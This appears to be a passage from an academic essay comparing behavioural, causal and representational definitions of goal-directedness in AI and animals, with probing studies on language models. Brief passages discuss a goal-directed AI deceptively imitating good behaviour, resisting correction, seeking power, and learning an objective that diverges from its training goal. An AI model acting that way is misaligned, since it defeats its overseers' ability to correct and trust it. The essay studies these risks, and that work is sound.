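In step 2, the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, whichever square the mouse reaches. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the ice to its policy disappears, which shows that reaching a particular square was only a means. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy remains, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph. In step 3, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it turns, and its policy stops responding to the cheese's location. That arrow is terminal, so the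 mouse's direction is a decision and getting the cheese is its goal.

The third step excludes things that would change in the same way even if the change had no effect on the outcome. Suppose a soft stone blocks a pipe and crumbles when somebody squeezes the pipe. The stone's size responds to the pipe, but it would crumble just as much in a dry pipe, where its size doesn't affect the flow of water.

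### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that, if the real system meets five conditions, the procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal and assigns them to the right agents.

- Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected part of the graph, separate from those of other agents.
- Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed.
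- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof shows why some of these conditions are necessary. The experimenter first makes every variable between a decision and its goal copy the one before, so the agent gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0. The agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last link, and the agent switches to 0, which reveals the arrow. When the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, both choices are equally good, and the third condition ensures that the agent doesn't switch without a reason.

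Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions. The theorem can contribute only so much to the dispute about overgeneration, because its fourth condition assumes that only decisions respond to their consequences in the way the procedure detects, and a critic would want that proved. The theorem shows that experiments can identify the agents in a world that contains only ideal agents and ordinary mechanisms.

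When the first condition fails, the procedure can give wrong results, as Kenton and colleagues themselves point out. If a person and a robot share one goal, the procedure counts them as a single agent. It can also miss an agent. For example, an employee's work may affect only her employer's profits, while her pay depends entirely on what the employer decides. None of her actions leads directly to her own goal, so the procedure does not count her work as a decision, even though she may be working hard to influence the employer.

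### Thermostats, trained policies and stones

If somebody alters a heater so that it cools, a working thermostat still switches it on in a cold room and makes the room colder. It does no better than a stuck thermostat, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have wired it the other way. The thermostat and the process that created it adapt when taken together, so by this definition the combined system is an agent.

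By the same reasoning, a frozen reinforcement-learning policy fails the test, but the process that trained it passes, because retraining in an altered environment would produce a different policy.

| System | What somebody changes | Response of the system alone | Response with its creation process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | The heater now cools | None | Designers reverse the wiring |
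| Thermostat stuck on by a fault | The heater now cools | None | None, since the fault keeps it on |
| Trained policy | Its actions have new effects | None | Retraining produces a new policy |
| Stone that happens to block a pipe | The pipe is wider | None | None |
| Mouse that can learn | The cheese moves | New policy | New policy |

The stone fails the test even when its history is included, because whatever shaped it was not influenced by the pipe. If a plumber had picked the stone to fit the pipe, the stone and the plumber together would pass, as the thermostat and its designers do.

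This criterion improves on measures of predictive success in two ways. The stuck thermostat fails it, despite getting the maximum score on maximum-entropy goal-directedness. A mouse with a single left-or-right choice can pass it, whereas Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices gives almost no basis for identifying an agent when a simple rule fully describes the behaviour.

The test also separates what a system is trying to influence from what it merely influences. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a proposed content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. If engineers build the model from past clicks and people start reacting differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks change, and so does the recommender's policy. The recommender is therefore adapting to how its recommendations change people. This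 is evidence that it influences them in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis had concluded that it would have no incentive to change their opinions.

The test's drawback is that it excludes many capable systems. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course all the way to the target, but if a mechanic connected its steering backwards, it would turn away from the heat and keep turning. A network with frozen weights that plays Go superbly would continue to surround territory if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. People dealing with either system in ordinary conditions would still benefit from treating it as having a goal.

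Kenton and colleagues reply that the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system, and that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. This explains why a thermostat seems purposeful, but it doesn't tell us which goal the finished system has. Suppose engineers train a policy in grids where the cheese is always on the left. If the cheese had been on the right, training would have produced a different policy, so the training process is directed at cheese. But once training has ended, the policy may go left wherever the cheese is. Anyone who attributed the training process's goal to such a policy would wrongly expect it to go right when the cheese was there.

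### What counts as a change of policy

Ryan Carey, commenting on an online summary by Kenton and colleagues, objected that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but nothing in a physical system dictates that division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that repeated interactions provide a natural division. He compared the reflex and the ant to the thermostat, since both would have been different had they evolved in a different world. He suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems such as humans, which can adapt without evolving again, but said his ideas about this were only half developed.

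Repetition does not fully settle Carey's question. Suppose a language model with fixed weights is navigating a grid, and somebody swaps the commands for left and right. After two wrong moves, the model compensates. It passes if its policy is the rule it is following at the time, which has changed, but fails if its policy is the complete function from everything it has read to its next move, which has not. The same problem arises for people, because a complete account of how someone would respond to every possible life history would never change either. To count people as agents, we have to treat a policy as something that experience can alter, and then a language model that learns from its mistakes within a single task should count too.

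MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree, which makes this problem less pressing. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, how many kinds of change it can handle, and how many goals it can take on. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. They rank humans above fish and fish above thermostats, and think language models can probably adapt by learning from others, the most advanced kind of adaptation they list.

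A failure to adapt is also hard to interpret, because the system may lack a goal or may not have found out about the change. *Discovering Agents* applies the test to changes that the system knows about, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the definition under the name "functional agency", includes the condition that the system be "aware" of the change. Awareness need not involve consciousness, since a mouse can become aware of slippery ice by slipping. An experimenter can explain the change to a person in words, but with an unfamiliar machine the experimenter first has to know what kind of evidence it can learn from.

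### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the graph includes. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the choice of thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal.

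They consider all three graphs reasonable descriptions and say that labels such as "decision" have meaning only relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues argue that every condition on agency is frame-dependent in this way. The original abstract of *Discovering Agents* claimed to provide an algorithm for discovering agents from data. Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

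In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' paper, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can alter it and people can observe it only through the variable it governs. He also thought most people would find it strange to call a thermostat and its history an agent, since they think of agents as physical systems. The experiments can also be impractical. With 20 two-valued variables, checking one pair could mean trying all 262,144 settings of the other 18. Everitt replies that the experiments need only be possible in principle, because their main value is to make claims about agents precise. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does little to help someone decide whether an actual system is an agent.

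Zachary Kenton expected, without proof, that a coarser choice of variables might change how many agents the procedure finds but not whether it finds any. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove a result that supports part of this. They show that, under two conditions, a coarse variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if it combines finer variables whose mechanisms never respond to any other mechanism. The conditions are that every coarse setting corresponds to some finer one, and that the coarse description keeps all the different inputs to the variable distinct.

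The condition about inputs matters because a fixed system can seem to change its policy when an observer records its inputs too coarsely. Suppose a switch turns on a heater only on cold days, and an observer records days only as "hot" or "not hot". If half of the "not hot" days are cold, the heater is on for half of them. In a winter when nine in ten are cold, it is on for nine in ten. The observer would see a policy that changes with the weather, although the wiring stays the same.

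Jørgensen and colleagues call a variable an agent if it always responds rationally for some utility function. They note that everything is then an agent with a constant utility, and they require a non-trivial agent to also behave differently in at least two contexts. The soft stone that crumbles when somebody squeezes the pipe still meets both conditions. It behaves differently when the pipe is squeezed, and any behaviour is optimal when every outcome has the same value. Kenton and colleagues' third step excludes the stone because it requires the change to depend on the effects of the stone's size.

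In a common reinforcement learning design, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents in this design. The actor's goal is a high rating and the critic's is an accurate prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its goal, although the whole system seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested a coarser graph with a single agent that seeks reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this graph gives the same results as the detailed one under the corresponding interventions, so both descriptions are correct.

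Their simulations suggest one way to choose between frames. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this reduced the error by 89% when the countries used median voting, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen dictated the result. One can therefore test how well a frame predicts the effects of interventions, though more than one frame may pass.

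### From adaptation to internal models

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that Kenton and colleagues, like others inspired by the intentional stance, model agents only from the outside. In their view, predicting behaviour does not explain what causes it, and a theory of agency has to explain how a system starts an action. They propose a system whose beliefs and desires change according to their own laws and set targets that lower-level processes follow. The adaptation test does identify a decision without explaining how the system makes it, but Ohmura and colleagues themselves place goal-directedness at the lowest of four levels of agency, below switching goals, generating goals and determining one's own acts. A behavioural test could therefore be adequate for goal-directedness without explaining how a system determines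 its own acts.

How a system adapts may also reveal what it has learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent whose performance stays close to optimal under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent always performs optimally. The proof reconstructs the model from the policies the agent adopts after each change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that can pursue different goals. It contrasts this with older methods that assign an agent whatever beliefs would make its behaviour optimal, even if those beliefs don't match anything the agent has learned about its real environment.

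A frozen thermostat adapts to none of these changes, so the theorems don't imply that it has such a model. For systems that do adapt, the proofs show that an observer can extract a model from their policies, but they don't show what form the model takes inside the system. A table that listed the best policy for every possible change would yield the same model, although nothing in the table would predict the consequences of an action.

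## Goals as internal representations that control behaviour

On one family of mechanistic definitions, having a goal means containing something that represents an outcome and helps to select the behaviour that leads to it. Suppose two satnavs direct a driver along the same route to the same address. One stores the address and a map, works out several routes and picks the quickest, while the other plays back a recorded list of turns. A passenger could not tell them apart by watching the journey, but only the first has a goal on these definitions, because only the first contains something that stands for the destination and helps to select the turns.

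Closing a road would expose the recording, because it would direct the car into the barrier. But systems can also differ in mechanism when no test of their behaviour would reveal it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. A non-deterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same symbol, while a deterministic one always has exactly one. For any non-deterministic automaton with *n* states, there is a deterministic one with at most 2ⁿ states that accepts the same strings of symbols by keeping track of every state the first could be in. The corresponding pair for goals would be a chess engine that looks ahead and a lookup table of its moves, which would behave identically despite working differently.

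### Representing the goal state

Frederick Adams and Roger Faber hold that a goal-directed system must represent its goal. In the simplest such system, one internal state represents the goal, another registers the current situation, and the system acts to reduce the difference between the two.

This account handles the cases that were problems for the cybernetic theory. Scheffler's cat is trying to catch a mouse because it represents catching one, whether or not a mouse exists. On this view, its goal depends on what it represents now, not on how it would have responded to salmon or cream.

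The view also suggests an experiment in which only the representation is changed. If a room is at 21° and a working thermostat is set to 20°, the heater is off, and turning the dial to 23° switches it on. A thermostat that is stuck on may also have a dial, but turning it has no effect, so the setting does not control anything. The experiment distinguishes the two thermostats without comparing how well a goal predicts their behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests for the same general purpose, to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one.

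Whether the working thermostat has a goal then depends on whether the position of its dial is a representation. If it is, the requirement excludes the stone and the broken thermostat but not all simple systems.

### Searching by an internal objective

A stricter definition requires the system to use its representation to compare options. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents. The paper's example of a system that doesn't qualify is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by considering possible tools and choosing one that would hold the water. The paper says the cap has a purpose, which is what somebody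 optimised it to do, but no goal of its own.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" accepts that a bottle cap has a "behavioural objective", meaning the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. For a bottle cap or a brick, this may be just a utility function constructed to fit whatever the object does. The paper treats this attribution as true but useless.

The objective an optimiser searches by can differ from the one its designers used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and that earns a reward only for reaching a door. During training, a program that seeks doors and a program that seeks red things earn the same reward and may make the same moves. If a new maze has blue doors and some red objects, the first program goes to a door and the second to a red object. Someone who could read the objective each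 program uses to score its plans could predict this difference without testing them in the new maze.

They illustrate the same gap with biological evolution, which, to a first approximation, selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, including plants, only follow rules of thumb that evolution has selected, but humans also search for ways to get what they want, and sometimes decide not to have children.

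The case for examining a system's internals is strongest when the system faces new circumstances. A system that computes its actions from an objective should keep pursuing that objective when its surroundings change. We have less reason to expect the same of a collection of reflexes that produced the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

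Their definition excludes the working thermostat, which compares a temperature with a setting but never compares two courses of action. It also admits some systems that few people would call agents. Learning algorithms count, because they search through possible settings of a network's weights for ones that score well. A program that fits a straight line to measurements by trying different slopes would also count.

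### Ngo and Shimi on whether to look inside

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues more generally for what he calls a cognitive definition of goals. He thinks expected utility theory is too broad because it fits practically any behaviour. The intentional stance, he argues, works only if the observer already has some idea which goals a system is likely to have, as people do for one another and for familiar artefacts, but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. He adds that neither approach allows for a system that is trying to achieve something but doesn't take the best action. A beginner at chess who gives away her queen may be trying as hard to win as a grandmaster, but her reasoning shows this and the move doesn't.

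Ngo thinks Hubinger and colleagues made a promising start, but he has doubts about the phrase "explicitly represented", because it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objects that their definition fails to separate a learning algorithm that adjusts weights step by step from a person making plans. He proposes six abilities instead, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

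- It understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- It considers a wide range of plans, including long ones.
- It chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
- Its choices take account of effects that are distant in space or time.
- It works as a whole toward the plan it has chosen.
- It changes the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these. A satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic jams does, to a limited extent, choose actions by their outcomes. Ngo was trying to describe the kind of goals that might lead an advanced AI to seek power, so it fits his purpose that simple devices score close to zero.

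Adam Shimi defends a behavioural definition in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He argues that people ultimately want to know how goal-directed systems will behave, for example whether they will resist correction. In his view, a structural definition is useful only because the structure makes certain behaviour more likely, so researchers would still need to describe the range of behaviours they have in mind. He also thinks structural knowledge is probably necessary for checking whether a system is goal-directed, since there may be no other practical way to find out what it would do. He says he could be wrong if nobody can describe the range of behaviours precisely.

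Shimi is right that an account of goals should connect with behaviour, but it doesn't follow that goals consist in behaviour. Whether a patient infects the people around her may depend entirely on how much she coughs, but doctors don't define the infection as a pattern of coughing. Okasha made the same point against Nagel. We also need to know the cause of behaviour to predict new cases. If the intentional stance has worked in every circumstance anyone has tested, that record alone doesn't explain why it should work in an untested one.

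A reader asked Shimi how his view could deal with deception, since a system with a goal could temporarily imitate any behaviour it was capable of. He answered that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. This may be enough for a definition, which can take all of a system's possible behaviour into account, but it is little help to a developer who has to decide whether to release the system before that happens. In practice, the two men both recommend examining the system's internals, in much the same way, but they disagree about whether this reveals the goal itself or only what the system would do.

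### Goals and habits

Psychologists call a rat's action goal-directed if the rat performs it because it expects a particular outcome and currently wants that outcome. They call the action habitual if the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. This use of "goal-directed" is narrower than the cybernetic theory's, because a rat acting from habit may still reach its food from many starting points and past many obstacles.

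In the standard test, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then spoils the food, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn by pressing that it now leads to food it dislikes. If it still presses less than a rat that likes the food, it must have been acting on some representation of what pressing leads to. After long training, rats often keep pressing even after the food is spoiled. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson conclude that only strictly controlled tests can establish whether an animal acts on intentions, and that seeing it approach food is not enough.

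The distinction roughly matches one in reinforcement learning between model-free and model-based methods. A model-free program stores how much reward it can expect after each action in each situation. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how one common method, Q-learning, corrects these estimates. After each action the program calculates an error,

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

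where *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its estimate for the action it has taken, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the situation it has now reached, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves the old estimate some way in the direction of the error.

Suppose a mouse that learns in this way opens a door, which brings no reward, and then eats the cheese behind it, which brings a reward of 10. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction covers half the error. On the first visit, the estimate for eating rises to 5, while the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. On the second visit, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The mouse has begun to value opening the door, although this has never directly brought a reward.

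If the mouse now eats cheese in another room and becomes ill, its estimate for the door is still 2.25. The mouse has no record that the door leads to cheese, so it will open the door as before and change its estimates only after eating the cheese behind it again. A model-based program stores where each action leads and what each outcome is worth. Once the value of cheese falls, it can calculate that opening the door gains nothing.

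The match is only rough, because a stored estimate in Q-learning still depends on past rewards, while many psychologists have thought of a habit as just a link between a situation and a response. But the comparison shows what representing an outcome adds. Both mice know how good the outcome of opening the door will be, but only the model-based mouse knows what that outcome is.

The lever test is still a test of behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' test changes what an action leads to and then lets the system learn again, so a model-free learner can pass it given enough time. The lever test instead requires the animal to combine two things it has learned separately. A behavioural definition could therefore distinguish habits from goals, as long as it covered what a system does in carefully chosen circumstances.

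### Learning to act for later rewards

Butlin argues that the most basic difference between agents and everything else lies in how a system learned to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour controlled by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, likes the taste, and learns to peck at red pellets. Its visual system has a state that occurs when red pellets are in view. Learning connects this state to pecking because of that correlation, and Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its makers built in the connection, so it performs no actions.

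Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement but argues that the theory still counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it produced an answer for each picture, received the correct label and adjusted its weights. It thus learned to answer "panda" when in an internal state that correlated with pandas, which meets Dretske's conditions. Butlin thinks that AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

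AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the right answer for each input and the system's answers have no effect on which input comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward and a new situation, which its own action helps determine. To succeed, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning had to learn both which moves score immediately and which lead to positions from which it could score later. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it selects some of its outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning an output's contribution to later success.

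The table compares his criterion with that of Hubinger and colleagues.

| System | Does it search by an internal objective? | Did it learn to act for later rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | No |
| Chess program with hand-written rules for planning | Yes | No |
| Atari program trained by Q-learning | Only by comparing its next moves | Yes |
| Program that learns a model of its world and plans with it | Yes | Yes |
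| Network trained to copy the Atari program's moves | Not by design | No |

The last row is the most contentious. A trainer who knows what the Atari program does in every position can use supervised learning to train a network to do the same. Butlin denies that this copy is an agent, because it did not learn from the effects of its moves. On his view, the original remains an agent even after its developers freeze its weights, because its actions still result from a history of learning from such effects. Kenton and colleagues test whether the finished system adapts, so they deny that the frozen program is an agent.

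This makes goals depend on a system's history, which may not show in its behaviour or internal structure. Two networks could have identical weights, one from reinforcement learning and one from copying, and only the first would have goals. Butlin accepts consequences of this kind. He holds that a perfect replica of a living adult that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent, because a history of learning supplies a standard of success, much as natural selection gives the heart its function. However, a difference in history that leaves no trace in a system does not help anyone predict what the system will do next.

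Butlin argued that a language model of the kind available in 2022, trained only to predict the next word of existing texts, is not an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the words it sees next. It is still not an agent when people use it to write long passages, even though each word it produces then becomes part of its input. It could become an agent through further training in which its outputs affected its later inputs and it had some way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would meet both conditions.

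Butlin does not intend his account to capture the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. A rat that presses a lever out of habit learned to do so because pressing brought food, so it could count as an agent with a goal in his sense even though it fails the psychologists' test.

### Conflicting goals and persistent ones

*Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) argues that definitions based on real internal representations should also require some unity of purpose, as the intentional stance already does. An observer who attributes beliefs and desires on the basis of behaviour has to find a reasonably coherent pattern. An engineer who finds representations inside a machine has no such guarantee, because each representation could be genuine while together they lead the machine to pursue outcomes that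 undermine each other.

Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of his friends. To achieve either, he has to weigh one against the other in a fairly stable way, instead of gorging himself one minute and making a show of restraint the next. Shea treats the mechanisms that produce this stability as one dimension along which systems can be more or less agentive. Systems with more sophisticated ways of pursuing goals have more need of these mechanisms. He doesn't require perfect unity, since a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

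Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on grids with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key. When the key was needed to open a door on the only route, the model succeeded every time. The researchers suspect that the instructions competed with an association from training, in which keys usually mean progress in a game. On Shea's account, such a conflict would make the model less of an agent but would not show that it has no goals.

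Unity of purpose does little to exclude simple systems, however. A thermostat has one setting and nothing for it to conflict with.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, add that a goal requires a persistent state recording which goal the system has chosen. The requirement makes sense because a complete description of a maze does not determine whether a mouse in it should look for cheese or water, so a mouse that consistently looks for cheese must carry some state that determines this choice. They want to build a powerful AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals, and their plan includes avoiding persistent recurrence, whether inside the system or through its environment.

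*Anxiety about the internal* reports that neuroscientists similarly describe goals as patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex that sustain themselves and remain stable for some time. The essay objects to theories that explain what these patterns represent by how similar they are to one another. Events either satisfy a goal or fail to, and similarity between patterns does not by itself determine which events would satisfy it.

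*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that challenges the requirement of persistence. The researchers looked inside language models for a state with the properties that the philosopher Michael Bratman attributes to goals. They found evidence that the models encoded the goal, but the models kept re-reading the part of the text that stated the task, encoding their progress and selecting the next operation, rather than forming the goal representation once and carrying it forward. If having a goal requires one continuously maintained representation, these models did not have goals. On Jerry Fodor's view, a goal must be something that can be satisfied, and the system must explicitly represent it whenever it causes behaviour. The researchers conclude that the encoding meets that standard.

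The second standard seems more reasonable here. A cook who checks the recipe before each step is following it just as much as one who has memorised it. The cook's persistent record is on the page, and the language model's is in the prompt. If Bengio and colleagues' requirement allows an external record, the model meets it. It would then be hard to say where the system with the goal ends, because changing the prompt would give the same network a different goal.

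A persistent record is not enough to give a system a goal, because the record must also control what the system does. The dial of the broken thermostat still records 20°, and a shopping list records what to buy, but neither the thermostat nor the list has a goal.

### Looking for goals inside neural networks

Researchers have not yet agreed on a mathematical definition for measuring an AI system's goals, as *Math for AI safety* acknowledges, so experimenters have had to choose substitutes. In early work, Xu and Rivera used the sparseness of the training signal, reasoning that a system with sparse rewards has to look far ahead to earn them.

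The study began with 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four possible actions. Half were paired with the best policy for a randomly chosen reward, and the other half with a random policy. A classifier then had to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most informative feature was whether the policy chose actions that left the state unchanged, which the best policies did less often. The next was how many other states the policy could reach, which was higher for the best policies. This part of the study examined features of behaviour rather than anything internal.

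Xu and Rivera then trained versions of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word), while others, the sparse versions, learned from one randomly chosen token in each text. A classifier learned to distinguish the two from the models' internal activations. When tested on models trained with a different set of problems, it rated those trained on one token as most likely to be sparse, those trained on ten as less likely, and those trained on every token as least likely, with more than 70 per cent accuracy for the last group.

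The classifier clearly found some trace of how the models were trained, but it is much less clear that the trace was a goal. Learning from one random word in a solution gives a model fewer corrections, but it doesn't require the model to plan toward that word. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary and say it is difficult to establish which systems are really goal-directed.

Arghal and colleagues looked for more specific content. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, ten times in each of 300 grids. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The model's performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

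To recover the model's map, the researchers trained a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer. On grids 11 squares wide, the linear probe identified 39.1 per cent of the squares correctly and the probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7 per cent. The map was blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, but the probe's best estimate was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids.

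They then checked the model's mistakes against its own map, as recovered by the probe. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map. Someone who turns left because her map is wrong may be as determined to reach her destination as someone with a good map, so this check is a promising way to separate a weak goal from a false belief. The figure needs some caution because two of the four moves in an open grid often lead toward the goal, so even random mistakes would sometimes be right on a slightly different map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the recovered maps less well than they fitted the real grids.

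The researchers could also partly decode the model's plans. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. The best probe for longer plans used activations from before the reasoning and predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The map became harder to recover after reasoning, with accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 per cent. The model may have been replacing information about the grid with information about what to do next.

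These probes found information about the goal's location, which a system can have without having the goal. A model told to avoid the square would also need to know where it was. To show that a representation controls behaviour, one has to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly, as with the thermostat's dial. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where their probes had read the map had no effect. They call the causal link an open problem.

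### One thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether trained probes could tell from a network's raw weights which of two artificial classification tasks it had learned. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of the tasks, which were easy enough for every network to master. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

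The result is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to find one pattern of weights that marks a given goal in every network. But part of the difficulty comes from reading weights one by one. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by a matrix *W*₁ and the result by a second matrix *W*₂. Its output depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. For any invertible matrix *A*,

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁,

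so infinitely many pairs of matrices produce exactly the same outputs. Their individual entries may have little in common, and yet anybody who multiplies them together can recover what the network does. A probe that fails to discover this multiplication from 1,000 examples hasn't shown that the information is missing. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the limitations of the probes might explain their result, though they think there is a deeper reason.

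The experiment provides even less evidence about goals in larger models. The small networks sorted points into classes, and by Butlin's criterion they were no more agents than AlexNet. The probes examined weights, whereas Xu and Rivera, and Arghal and colleagues, examined activations, which show what a network is doing with a particular input. Xu and Rivera's models were also all versions of one original network, so the same activation probably meant something similar in each. Their success therefore does not show that a classifier would work on an unrelated model.

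### Many mechanisms and outside conditions

Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion also has philosophical support that doesn't depend on their experiment. Two systems that work in radically different ways may look equally directed at cheese, and even one system may contain several algorithms for finding it. If so, having the goal can't consist in having a particular kind of internal state.

A defender of representations can agree that no particular internal pattern is necessary, because a state counts as a goal by virtue of its role. A satnav can store an address as coordinates or as a postcode, on a chip or on a disc, and in each case the stored state represents the destination and is used to select the route. An experimenter can check this role by changing the state. This answers the objection to the definition, but the definition is still hard to apply because the experimenter has to find the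 right state again in each new kind of system.

They also object that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An astronaut may believe that she is travelling to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. Inspecting the mouse or the astronaut would not reveal the whole goal.

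The usual reply distinguishes the internal state that controls behaviour from what that state refers to. The mouse's representation of something yellow is inside the mouse and steers its legs, but the mouse's surroundings and history may help determine that the representation refers to cheese. Goals can still be representations on this view, but inspecting a system's internal states is less likely to settle what its goal is. If the mouse runs to a yellow sponge, it has either found what it wanted or made a mistake, and its internal states are the same in both cases. The same problem arises for Dretske's bird, whose visual state occurred with both red things and food throughout its training. Inspection can rule out many candidate goals, such as the function made to fit the twitching robot, but it doesn't always leave exactly one.

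A goal-directed system may also have no representation of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task. From this, Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse doesn't need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* found that the models also encoded their progress. But progress is always toward something, so a system that tracks it must be sensitive to the outcome in some way. The finding therefore counts against definitions that require a separate internal label for the goal, but much less against those that require only some internal state with the right role.

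### Simple systems without representations

The last objection is that representational definitions leave out too much. Biologists have explained, without mentioning representations, how flatworms regrow lost parts and how bacteria find food. If these are examples of goal-directedness, a definition that requires representations wrongly excludes them.

One reply is to accept the exclusion and say that such organisms only appear to have goals. Hubinger and colleagues take this view of plants, which they describe as not "trying" to achieve anything. Another reply is to count simpler states as representations, perhaps as part of a graded account such as Leonard Dung's. But an observer may then be able to read almost any internal state as a representation of something, in which case the stone would count as an agent again.

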